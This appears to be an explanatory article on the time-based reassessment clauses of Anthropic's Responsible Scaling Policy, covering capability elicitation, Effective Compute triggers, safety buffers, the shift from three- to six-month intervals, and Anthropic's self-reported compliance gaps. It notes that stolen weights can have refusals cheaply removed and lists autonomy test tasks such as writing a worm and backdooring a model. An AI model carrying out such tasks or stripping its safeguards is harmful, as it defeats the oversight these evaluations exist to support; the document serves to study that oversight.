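# Time-based reassessment clauses in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and their revisions

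## Why would a model that has already been tested need testing again?

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from the Claude family of AI models, which Anthropic develops. Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023 and defined catastrophic risks as very large-scale harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it (Anthropic, 2023). Under the policy, Anthropic tests its models for dangerous capabilities and ties the results to the security and deployment measures it must have. Each version has also set a period after which Anthropic must test again or, since 2026, report again.

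A model may need testing again because people develop new methods for getting work out of it. Its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, stay fixed after training unless someone trains it further, so the same test run in the same way should give roughly the same result a year later.

### What the evaluations look for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would make a catastrophe materially more likely. In version 1.0, Anthropic named two sources of danger. One was misuse, where people use the model to cause harm, for instance with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The other was autonomy and replication, where the model spreads and acts without human direction. For autonomy, Anthropic drew up a list of tasks and counted an aggregate success rate of 50 per cent as an early sign of self-replication. Evaluations could also run in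 stages, starting with a quick multiple-choice test and moving to more demanding work only if the model scored well.

These tests measure what a model can do, whether or not it would normally do it. A commercial model that refuses to discuss pathogens would score badly on a biology test even if it had the knowledge, and Anthropic treated that as a false negative that evaluators must take care to avoid. Its reason was that a model might be stolen. Anthropic believed that someone with the weights could almost certainly remove the trained refusals for less than 1 per cent of what the model had cost to train, so refusals offer little protection after a theft. Getting a model to show its full ability in a test is known as elicitation. Evaluators who do it poorly will get a low score from a capable model, and they can't tell from the score alone that the model is capable.

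### From a test result to a safeguard

Version 1.0 linked test results to safeguards through AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 covered models that clearly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, in ASL-2, which covered models with early signs of dangerous capabilities that were too unreliable to matter much in practice. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. It would require much stronger security for its weights, and experts would have to try to break its protections before release. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but committed to defining it before first training an ASL-3 model.

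If a model reached the warning line for the next level, Anthropic would either activate that level's safeguards or, if these did not yet exist, pause training and investigate. A separate provision covered models already on the market. If it became apparent that evaluators had failed to draw out a released model's full capabilities, and that it could in fact pass the evaluations, Anthropic undertook to halt deployment to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks, a commitment that has practical effect only if someone re-examines models after release.

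According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in October 2024 Anthropic narrowed "ASL" to mean only groups of safeguards and introduced the term "Capability Threshold" for the level of ability that calls for them. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. The 2026 policy lists four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. For each, Anthropic gives its own planned mitigations and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

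A threshold finding also no longer has to rest on a test of an existing model. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research and development, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card (the document that describes a new model's tests and their results) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic placed that model below the threshold and called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model, while the prospectus concerns the company's trajectory.

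### How a result goes out of date

Under Anthropic's first definition of ASL-3, a model qualified if it had the dangerous capability either immediately or after further post-training work equal to less than 1 per cent of its total training cost. Anthropic defined "post-training techniques" as the best elicitation techniques it was aware of "at the time". The same unaltered weights could therefore fall short of ASL-3 in September and qualify in December, if Anthropic had learned of better techniques in between.

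Several techniques can produce such a change. The simplest is a better prompt, which words the question in a way that draws out a fuller answer. Tools give the model a search engine, a code interpreter or specialist software. Scaffolding is the program around a model that breaks a job into pieces, keeps notes between them and feeds error messages back. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, does change the weights, but a thief can fine-tune a stolen copy while the developer's own copy stays as it was when tested.

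A user can also use more computation on each answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before answering. In best-of-N sampling, it produces N answers and a person or program keeps the best. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. A success rate of 5 per cent on a single attempt becomes about 64 per cent over twenty, provided that the selector can recognise a correct answer. Checking is easy for a computer program that either runs or crashes, but may not be for a laboratory protocol.

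On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations from the RSP's first year lacked basic elicitation of this sort, including best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting, though it judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. Even so, these gaps show that a result can be too low on the day of the test, before any new technique has appeared.

How much of this matters depends on who has the model. An ordinary customer can write prompts, attach tools and build a scaffold, but can fine-tune the model only if the developer sells that service. Someone who steals the weights can do all of this, including fine-tuning, without being monitored. In 2023 Anthropic said there was a small risk that a stolen ASL-3 model could survive and spread after new developments in post-training, because it was hard to estimate how significant those developments might be.

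### A worked example

In a hypothetical evaluation, a model must complete a job of ten steps in order, such as setting up a server, installing software and finding a fault in it. If it gets any step wrong, it fails the job. The pass mark is a 50 per cent chance of completing the whole job. At its release in January, the model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, so its chance of completing the job is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. It fails the evaluation, and the developer releases it with the lighter set of safeguards.

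By July someone has written a better scaffold. After each step, a program checks the outcome and, if the step has failed, restores the previous state and lets the model try once more. If the checker detects every failure and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, each step now succeeds 99 per cent of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9), and the whole job succeeds about 90 per cent of the time (0.99^10). Even a checker that detects only half of the failures raises the job's success rate to about 57 per cent, which is still a pass.

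The weights are the same in July as in January, and the January result is still a correct record of what the model did with the January scaffold, but it is no longer a good guide to what a competent user can obtain. The gain is this large because the task has many steps. On a one-step task, the same scaffold would have raised the success rate only from 90 to 99 per cent, and the model would have passed in January anyway. Real models do not fail independently at each step, and a model that gets step six wrong will probably get it wrong again on the second attempt, so the arithmetic shows how a gain can arise, not how large gains usually are.

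### Why training compute alone is a poor trigger

Anthropic chose Effective Compute as the measure for deciding when to test models in training. By Anthropic's definition, a model's Effective Compute is roughly how much computation (compute) a developer would have needed to produce it if methods of pretraining and fine-tuning had not improved. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Raw compute would understate progress because developers keep finding training methods that get more from each unit of compute.

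Anthropic proposed to estimate Effective Compute by tracking how capabilities scale, and gave cross-entropy loss on a test set as an example. This loss is the average of −log *q* over text the model has not trained on, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the word (strictly, the fragment of a word) that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Suppose a developer has plotted loss against compute for models trained by an old method. To find a new model's Effective Compute, the developer measures its loss and reads off the compute at which the old method would have reached the same loss. A model trained by a better method with 2 units of compute might match the loss the old method reaches at 4 units. Its Effective Compute is then 4, a fourfold increase over an old-method model trained with 1 unit.

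Version 1.0 required an evaluation after every such fourfold jump, including in the middle of training. But the scaffold in the worked example doesn't change the model's loss on a fixed text, so by this measure the January and July systems are equal. Fine-tuning on a narrow task may leave the loss unchanged, or even worsen it, while making the model much better at that task. Effective Compute could in principle include a scaffold's benefit, expressed as the amount of extra training that would have produced the same score. But someone would first have to run the model with the new scaffold, which is the test the trigger was supposed to prompt. A more basic problem is that a finished model has no training run under way, so there is no jump in scale to set off the trigger.

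Anthropic therefore added a second trigger based on time, which called for an evaluation every three months "to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements". Elapsed time is a crude proxy for progress in elicitation, since several important techniques or none may appear in three months, but anyone can tell when an evaluation is due without measuring anything.

The two triggers worked together with a safety buffer, the gap between the capability at which an evaluation gives warning and the capability that is dangerous. Anthropic aimed for a buffer of 6x in Effective Compute, wider than the 4x between evaluations. A model that finished one evaluation just under the warning line could grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. Any post-training gains during a scale-up had to fit within that remaining 1.5x. A released model that was no longer growing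 had the whole 6x available, if the evaluators placed the warning line correctly, and the calendar trigger was meant to prompt a retest before improved elicitation used it up. In 2023 Anthropic already anticipated that higher levels of risk might warrant a more conservative buffer, to account for the pace at which post-training and elicitation techniques develop.

### Re-testing and re-analysis

Reassessment can mean either re-testing or re-analysis. Re-testing means running dangerous-capability evaluations again on a released model, preferably with the best elicitation now available. Re-analysis means reconsidering the model's risk using only existing results.

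Whether re-analysing the old results is adequate or a new run is needed depends on what has changed since the first assessment. If the threshold has moved, re-analysis may be enough, because an analyst can compare the old score with the new threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in July 2026. Re-analysis may also be enough when outside defences improve. Anthropic noted in 2023 that a model might later drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if, say, biological defences advanced, because the levels measure risk against a baseline. If elicitation has improved, re-analysis is much weaker. In the worked example, an analyst with the January logs could calculate that the new scaffold would put the success rate between 35 and 90 per cent, depending on how many failures the checker catches. The pass mark lies inside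 that range, so the analyst would need a new run to determine whether the model falls above or below it.

A fresh test of an old model is arguably most informative once a newer, stronger model has crossed a capability threshold and received stronger safeguards. The newer model's result then no longer limits how capable the older one could be, and the older one may still be on sale with the lighter safeguards it received at launch. There is a reasonable argument that re-testing is otherwise seldom worth the trouble, since serious evaluations take a long time. If a developer tests the newer model with current techniques and finds it safely below the threshold, the developer can infer that the older one is below it too, unless the older one is better at the dangerous task in question.

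### The versions of the policy

Anthropic has changed the time rule twice, in October 2024 and in February 2026. Its changelog records no change to the interval in the smaller revisions. Version 3.4 is the latest known version. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a TechCrunch report from early November 2026 that Anthropic was considering a further update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

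| Version | Effective date | Time rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Evaluation every 3 months |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Comprehensive assessment after 6 months of accumulated post-training enhancements |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | As in 2.0 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | As in 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Risk Report (on the risks of Anthropic's models) every 3 to 6 months |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | As in 3.0 |
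| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | As in 3.0 |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | As in 3.0, with refined rules for analyses of single models between reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | As in 3.0, with coverage up to a date at most 30 days before publication |

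## What did the 2023 policy require every three months, and was it done?

Version 1.0, under the heading "Timing", required Anthropic to test its models after every fourfold increase in Effective Compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tooling. The rule stayed in force for almost thirteen months, until version 2.0 replaced it on 15 October 2024. Anthropic has reported one late round of tests from that period, which finished three days after it was due. Its public accounts from May and October 2024 give no dates for individual rounds, so outsiders can only partly confirm that it tested on schedule.

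### Whether the rule covered released models

The sentence begins "During model training and fine-tuning", so a strict reader could conclude that it does not cover a model that Anthropic has finished and put on sale. Other parts of version 1.0 support this reading. In the introduction, Anthropic wrote that its commitments mainly concerned the internal testing and development of future, more powerful versions of Claude and did not alter current uses. In the summary table, it listed the evaluation for ASL-3 warning signs as taking place "when training".

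On that reading, however, the three-month trigger would add very little, because it would matter only when a training run had gone a full quarter without a fourfold jump. The purpose Anthropic gave for the trigger also supports a wider reading, because people build new tools around a finished model without training it. And Anthropic wrote a separate step, (2d), for deployed models that turn out to be more capable than their tests showed. The wider reading, on which the rule covered released models, makes better sense of the policy as a whole.

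Anthropic appears to have taken the wider view. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 20 May 2024, the company described its current testing routine and said it would "re-test our most capable model every 3 months" to account for better fine-tuning. That model was then Claude 3 Opus, which customers had been using since March.

The May wording is narrower than the 2023 rule because it leaves out tooling and covers only the most capable model, rather than Anthropic's "models" in general. Under the May wording, a model no longer needs re-testing once a stronger one replaces it, so a company that released a stronger model every three months would never have to re-test a released one. Claude 3 Opus was Anthropic's most capable model for about fifteen weeks, until Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. That was long enough for only one re-test to fall due.

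### How to count three months

Version 1.0 also left open when the three-month interval begins and ends. Suppose evaluators start one round on 1 February and finish it on 1 March. They must start the next round by 1 May if the interval runs from start to start, or finish it by 1 June if the interval runs from finish to finish. A round that starts on 1 May and takes a month meets both rules, but one that takes five weeks, because the evaluators want to try another way of drawing out the model's abilities, meets only the first.

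Measuring the interval from the end of one evaluation round to the end of the next is better for people who rely on the results, because it limits how old the latest completed assessment can be. However, more careful testing can then make a round late, and evaluators may find it hard to predict how long a round will take. Anthropic warned in 2023 that serious evaluations might be very time-consuming because they would probably require fine-tuning. In May 2024 it added that trials comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine need good expert baselines and enough participants. Three months is short for such work. When Anthropic reported its late round, it counted to the day it completed the evaluations, but it also called the definition of the interval ambiguous.

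It is also unclear whether Anthropic counted the three months separately for each model or kept a single count for the whole company. With a single count, testing a new model before release would also reset the date of the next evaluation, and Anthropic might never retest the older model.

### What followed if a released model passed

Under step (2d), if Anthropic discovered that a deployed model could pass the evaluations after all, it would stop deploying the model to new customers and check existing deployments for risks serious enough to count as a safety emergency. In an emergency, it would quickly work to add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly. It would then carry out a detailed post-mortem and change its policy. Anthropic did not expect to withdraw the model in most cases because, with the safety buffer, a model that had only just passed should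 still be below the dangerous level.

The policy called for a much harsher response if a model had actually surpassed the next ASL during training. Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights and call a meeting of senior staff, including the chief executive, to decide whether the model was dangerous enough to justify deleting the weights.

The three-month rule was the only provision that could require evaluators to retest released models on a schedule, assuming it applied to them. Without it, Anthropic might still learn that a deployed model could pass a capability test, either from an outside researcher or from its own work on a newer model.

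Step (2d) refers to capabilities that evaluators had "under-elicited", a word that fits a poor test better than a good test made outdated by later techniques. The January evaluators in the worked example of the January and July scaffolds did nothing wrong, but it would be odd to exclude such a case from step (2d), since a user can obtain the same capability whether the original test was careless or just old.

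### How much room the buffer left

Anthropic's expectation that it could keep selling most models depended on the size of the buffer. A model still in training could grow fourfold between evaluations, which left only 1.5x of the 6x buffer for everything else, including three months of improvements in elicitation.

Elicitation and continued training could both use up this margin. Anthropic said it made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue safely during an evaluation. If training adds 20 per cent to Effective Compute in that time, the margin left for better prompts, tools and scaffolds shrinks to 1.25x. If it adds 50 per cent, no margin is left. These figures are illustrative, since Anthropic did not publish how much of the margin was meant for each.

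If only better elicitation uses up the 1.5x margin over three months, the gain is about 14 per cent a month, or roughly fivefold over a year. If elicitation improved any faster, a model that also grew fourfold could pass the dangerous level between evaluations.

A released model is no longer growing, so if it starts just below the warning line and better elicitation adds the equivalent of 1.5x each quarter, it takes a little over thirteen months to reach the dangerous level. A re-test at three months would find it above the warning line but still a factor of four below the dangerous level. On these assumptions, a three-month interval is cautious for a released model, and missing a single round would not be a disaster. For higher ASLs, Anthropic suggested that it might evaluate after every twofold increase, which would leave a factor of three of the same buffer.

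The definition of ASL-3 already allowed for post-training work costing less than 1 per cent of what the model cost to train. This allowance can't simply be added to the 1.5x margin, which measures the gain from such work rather than its cost. A cheap scaffold may improve a model as much as a large increase in training compute would. The allowance also covered only the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time, whereas the buffer had to absorb techniques nobody had invented yet.

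Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks for the autonomy evaluation, including writing a simple worm that spreads across poorly secured machines and fine-tuning an open-source language model to insert a backdoor. It aimed for tasks that would take a human expert between two and eight hours. Anthropic set a cautious pass mark of at least one success in ten attempts at a task, because it expected that a 10 per cent success rate would be easy to raise much further. Passing at least half the tasks, meaning three of the five, triggered the warning. Evaluators could spend about $1,000 on each attempt, and Anthropic said they should raise that budget to allow for known elicitation improvements they had not yet implemented.

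The once-in-ten rule makes the evaluation sensitive to small gains. If a model succeeds on 5 per cent of independent attempts at every task, it has about a 40 per cent chance of passing any one task and a 32 per cent chance of passing at least three. If a better scaffold raises its success rate to 10 per cent, those chances rise to 65 and 77 per cent. This sensitivity is meant to give early warning, but it also means that a reassuring result can go out of date after a fairly modest improvement.

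### The rounds between September 2023 and October 2024

Counting from the day the policy took effect, the three-month points fall on 19 December 2023 and on 19 March, 19 June and 19 September 2024, though Anthropic may have counted from an earlier evaluation. By September 2023, Anthropic had tested a model similar to Claude 2 for biological capabilities and had worked with the Alignment Research Center on tests of autonomy. Both sets of results placed the model strictly below ASL-3, but the policy doesn't say when the tests took place.

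Anthropic mentioned no December 2023 round of testing in its May 2024 reflections or its October 2024 self-review, but one may still have taken place. Version 1.0 committed Anthropic to share evaluation results after deployment "where possible", in some cases with a delay, and set no deadline for publishing the results of a quarterly re-test. A round that found nothing new could easily have gone unreported.

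The evidence is better for early 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024), released in March with Claude 3 Opus and two smaller models, covers the catastrophic risk assessments promised in the RSP, so at least some of the testing must have come before the release. Anthropic also produced a separate evaluations report on Claude 3 Opus, dated May 2024, but the tests it describes may have been run much earlier. On 20 May, Anthropic still described the Claude 3 Opus evaluations as its most recent. If they were all done before the release, they were at least eleven weeks old by then and the next round was almost due.

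It is unclear what Anthropic's May statement on re-testing described. Anthropic wrote it in the present tense, as an account of what the company did, but only two three-month points had passed by then, and Claude 3 Opus had been on sale for less than three months. Any scheduled re-test of a released model before that date would most likely have involved the Claude 2 family, which Anthropic did not mention. The statement may also have described a routine that Anthropic had adopted but not yet had reason to carry out on Opus.

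In the May evaluations report, Anthropic's teams gave a rough, informal estimate of what three more months of work on elicitation could do for Claude 3 Opus without further pretraining. They put the chance of the model crossing the warning line for autonomy at about 30 per cent, with the same figure for crossing at least one line for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and 5 per cent for cyberattacks. If the three outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one crossing would be about 53 per cent. It could be as low as 30 per cent if the same improvement carried the model over several lines together. The estimate is a strong argument for testing the model again after three months, even though Anthropic expected to revise the lines and a crossing would have been a warning, not proof of danger.

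Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, a day after the third three-month point. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the model outperformed Claude 3 Opus but had not reached the 4x threshold for the full evaluation protocol, and that Anthropic tested it anyway. Anthropic measured the model's knowledge of CBRN subjects and its ability to help non-experts with related tasks, tested whether it could find and exploit vulnerabilities in security challenges, and judged autonomy by whether it could write code that passed pre-defined tests. Anthropic had set "thresholds of concern" in advance and planned to convene a council of staff and outside experts if the model exceeded them. The model did not exceed them, and Anthropic classed it as ASL-2. The UK government's AI Safety Institute also tested a near-final version, and METR, which evaluates AI models, did an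 initial study of capabilities relevant to autonomy.

Anthropic's reason for running these tests is puzzling, because the three-month rule required an evaluation at about this time, whatever had happened to Effective Compute. Anthropic did not discuss that rule in the addendum. It wrote that regular safety testing before a release was important "even if not formally required by our RSP", which makes sense if the 4x trigger was the only one. Anthropic may have re-tested Claude 3 Opus separately to meet the three-month rule and not published the results. It may also have overlooked the rule when it wrote the addendum, or thought that it did not apply.

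The addendum includes one result that comes close to a re-test of Claude 3 Opus. On an internal coding evaluation, Claude 3 Opus solved 38 per cent of the problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64 per cent. The models had to fix bugs or add features in open-source codebases, and could run their code and correct it as they went. Anthropic described its tests for dangerous autonomy as similar to this evaluation, so at some point before 20 June it had run Claude 3 Opus on much the same kind of work. But it presented the score as a comparison between products, and published no new Opus scores for CBRN or cyber risks. It also reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than Opus in risk-relevant areas. It may have established this by running Opus on the new evaluations, or by comparing the two models on tests that had not changed.

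The evidence for a September 2024 round is indirect. In its October self-review, Anthropic stated that its "most recent evaluations" had finished three days late, but did not name the model or give a date. These were more likely a round completed in or around September than the June tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If no round had followed the June tests, the next would have been due by about 20 September and more than three weeks overdue on 15 October, and Anthropic reported no such lapse. This inference is weaker if the self-review covered a period that had ended earlier, or if Anthropic did not count the June tests as a round under the policy. A September round may have been a re-test of the released Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a first test of the upgraded version that Anthropic released on 22 October.

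| Three-month point | Public evidence of a test round | Public evidence of a released model tested again |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2023 | None in Anthropic's May or October 2024 accounts | None in those accounts |
| 19 March 2024 | Risk assessments in the Claude 3 model card | None in those accounts; Claude 3 Opus was a new model |
| 19 June 2024 | Tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published on 20 June | An undated coding score for Claude 3 Opus |
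| 19 September 2024 | The undated late round in the October self-review | Possible, but Anthropic did not name the model |

### The October 2024 self-review

Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published the findings of its first review of its own compliance. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) summarizes them, and the policy updates page has a longer list. Anthropic found that it had fallen short of the full letter of the policy in four ways and judged that all of them posed minimal risk to the safety of its models.

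The three-day delay is the least worrying of the four. Anthropic said its teams had used the time to improve elicitation, which led to better evaluations, and it cited the episode when it extended the interval to six months. At the illustrative rate of 1.5x a quarter, the gain over three days is about 1.3 per cent. The admission is useful mainly as evidence that Anthropic was tracking the interval closely enough to notice a small overrun. It also implies that Anthropic believed its other rounds had been on time, although it did not list them.

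Version 1.0 required Anthropic to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. Every quarter, the officer had to report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of Anthropic's governing bodies, on how the company was implementing the policy, noting any deficiencies. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post during the first year. His reports should show whether a round took place in December 2023, but the policy did not require Anthropic to publish them.

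Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with an evaluation it considered a stronger test of work that takes an expert two to eight hours, but it acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Version 1.0 can be read either way. In it, Anthropic described the five tasks as examples that would almost certainly change substantially. But it also defined the ASL-3 level of autonomy by success on the tasks in the appendix, and named a slight change to the set of evaluations as an example of a policy update. Before acting on such an update, Anthropic had to consult the Trust, get the board's approval, and record the change in the policy.

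A company that can replace a test shortly before its model takes it may choose one that the model is likely to fail, even without meaning to. Anthropic had recognised this problem in May, when it wrote that specifying results in advance helps prevent commercial pressure from weakening standards, though the thresholds may be crude. The published description of the coding tests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that they differ from the 2023 tasks, but without scores on both sets, an outsider can't tell whether a model that failed the new tests would have passed the old ones.

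The missing elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N sampling and chain-of-thought prompting, matter more, because the three-month rule existed to catch gains from such techniques. Version 1.0 called for techniques close to Anthropic's best, and the company was already using such methods elsewhere. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet addendum reports results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude 3 Opus scored 50.4 per cent with a single chain-of-thought answer to each question, and 59.5 per cent with five worked examples in the prompt and a majority vote over 32 answers. The same change raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 59.4 to 67.2 per cent. On MMLU, a broader multiple-choice test, adding chain-of-thought to a prompt with five examples raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by only 1.7 percentage points, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the test.

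Anthropic thought better technique might have produced slightly higher scores on the affected evaluations, but it considered the risk low because, it said, the results still showed its models were "sufficiently far from the thresholds". This argument is sound if the distance is much larger than the missing gain. But a weak test also makes the distance look larger than it is, and the informal estimates for Claude 3 Opus suggest that at least the warning lines, which Anthropic had deliberately set below the dangerous level, were not far away.

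Anthropic disclosed the gaps in an internal capability report and began to track them systematically. It had already reported in May that its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's own evaluations, had raised possible under-elicitation alongside the Claude 3 Opus report. The board received the team's comments, and Anthropic summarised them for the US Department of Commerce. The public had much less information, since Anthropic's October account did not identify the affected evaluations or give scores with and without the missing techniques.

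The remaining shortfall was that Anthropic had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain, which it did not name, to establish the 6x safety buffer. Doing so would require estimating how much additional Effective Compute separates a model that just passes the test from one that is dangerous, and nobody had yet trained the dangerous model. Anthropic could not confidently predict this gap with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough estimates.

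Anthropic judged the risk minimal for now because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it added that it might need quantitative predictions in future. In May, it had written that each new generation of models had emergent capabilities, which made the properties of future models unusually hard to anticipate. Both statements can be true, since average performance can improve smoothly while ability at a particular task jumps, but a buffer exists largely to absorb such jumps. In the unnamed domain, Anthropic could not show that a model just below the warning line had a sixfold margin, or therefore that the gains from three months of better elicitation would stay within it.

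## What did the 2024 rewrite change?

In version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six and dropped the 6x safety buffer. It also added a short initial check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed, and would run the full set of tests only if the model was.

### The preliminary assessment

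Section 3 of version 2.0 opens with a commitment to test models "routinely" to find out whether they are far enough below the Capability Thresholds for ASL-2 safeguards to remain appropriate. Anthropic calls a short check a preliminary assessment and a full round of testing a comprehensive assessment. It committed to running preliminary assessments "on both new and existing models, as needed". The mention of existing models makes clear that the rule covers models already on sale, which version 1.0 had left open. But "as needed" lets Anthropic decide which of those models to check and when.

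A model counted as notably more capable if it did better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains by a margin worth at least 4x in Effective Compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, such as better prompts and scaffolds, had accumulated. Anthropic measured the elicitation improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their size, and it said it was still looking for one. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment when neither condition applied.

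Anthropic also changed how it described Effective Compute. In 2023 it gave loss on a test set as an example measure. In 2024 it defined a K-fold increase as the improvement on relevant tasks that would come from training the baseline model with K times the compute. It planned to track this during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science. This measure is more closely related to dangerous tasks than loss on general text, but it still misses gains from a new scaffold, so usually only the calendar condition can trigger retesting of a released model.

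Even a new model needed no further testing if it met neither condition. Suppose Anthropic comprehensively assesses a model in January and finishes another in April with three times the Effective Compute. It can release the April model without a comprehensive assessment. If a third model in May has 1.5 times the Effective Compute of the April model, it has 4.5 times that of the January model and needs a comprehensive assessment. The baseline moved only when Anthropic completed a comprehensive assessment, so a developer couldn't avoid the compute condition by releasing a series of small improvements.

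### What a comprehensive assessment had to show

In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any relevant threshold without "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Widely accessible techniques were those that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or large custom infrastructure. Anthropic included some headroom in case someone modified the model through its fine-tuning products, or stole it in the months after testing. A good assessment was therefore meant to stay valid for some time, although Anthropic conceded that these future effects were very difficult to estimate.

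The evaluators first mapped how someone might use the model to cause a catastrophe, then ran tests that could give strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. They had to test versions without safety mechanisms that might hide a capability, and to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, they had to do basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. They also had to forecast how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next round of tests.

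Anthropic put the results in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on it. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold, upgrade to ASL-3 safeguards, and check whether even those were sufficient. This was stricter than version 1.0 in one respect, because failure to rule out a dangerous capability was enough to require the upgrade.

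For a released model, however, the immediate consequences were milder than under step (2d) of the 2023 policy, which would have stopped deployment to new customers. If Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at once, it could keep selling the model with interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some responses or switching to a less capable model in the affected field. Anthropic would withdraw the model only if these measures were inadequate. One commenter on Anthropic's announcement of the new policy considered this slightly worse than the old rule, because the interim measures could continue more or less indefinitely and the old rule had at least called for a post-mortem and a change of policy.

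The rewrite also changed the capability thresholds, and therefore what a re-test could trigger. Version 2.0 set one threshold for CBRN weapons and one for autonomous AI research. The ASL-3 autonomy evaluation had been based on the ability to do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Version 2.0 made that ability a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation but did not automatically trigger ASL-3 safeguards. Cyberattacks had no formal threshold. Anthropic promised to test for them before or after deployment and hoped to publish updates about every six months, so the calendar condition applied less clearly to cyber risk than to weapons.

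### Forecasts in place of the 6x buffer

Anthropic explained in the changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently the exact buffer it needed, though it kept such a buffer as an aspiration. This is consistent with its self-review, in which it had admitted falling short on the buffer. Anthropic also dropped the rule that evaluators should allow for elicitation worth 1 per cent of training compute, and told them instead to match the effort an attacker would be likely to make.

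Anthropic replaced the buffer with forecasts of how much widely available elicitation might improve and how the model would do on the same tasks when the next round of testing began. It called these forecasts informal estimates and said it would try to improve them until it could rely on them for risk judgments, which implies that it could not yet do so. With a 6x buffer, evaluators knew where to put the warning line, but the forecasts had no fixed consequence. For example, a forecast that a model had a 30 per cent chance of reaching the line within six months did not by itself require anyone to test sooner or add safeguards. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase, but did not have to.

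Anthropic or outsiders could check such a forecast only if evaluators ran the same tasks again. In the changelog, Anthropic gave another reason for abandoning tests specified in advance: its most accurate tests changed frequently. If the tests change between rounds, evaluators need to keep some of the old ones to check their forecasts, which version 2.0 does not require.

An estimate in version 2.0 suggests that the old buffer would have been too small for the new six-month interval. In a note on the AI research threshold, Anthropic informally estimated that post-training enhancements contribute 3x a year in Effective Compute. At that rate, they would contribute about 1.32x in three months and 1.73x in six. The 2023 policy's 6x buffer left 1.5x for such gains when a model had grown just under fourfold since its last evaluation, so it would have covered three months of progress but run out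 after about four and a half.

Anthropic did not give this as a reason for removing the buffer, and the problem arises only for a model still in training. A released model would use up 1.73x of the full 6x in six months. In the critique *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer who compares AI companies' commitments, also thought 3x a year might be too high. The six-month interval would fit within the old margin if the true rate were 2.25x a year or less.

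### Why six months?

Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because the three-month schedule had forced its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. This is plausible. If a round takes a month, going from four rounds a year to two saves two months, which evaluators can spend on better tests or on making each round twice as long. The round that finished three days late is a small example of the conflict between frequent and thorough testing. Anthropic did not publish how long its rounds took or how many people they occupied, so it is hard to judge how severe the conflict was.

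The argument supports running fewer full rounds better than it supports doing nothing between them. Anthropic could have run a small fixed set of tests every three months on its best released model, with the newest scaffold, and run the full round only twice a year. The preliminary assessment resembles this arrangement, but for a released model it doesn't require any new elicitation, only a check of the date of the last comprehensive assessment.

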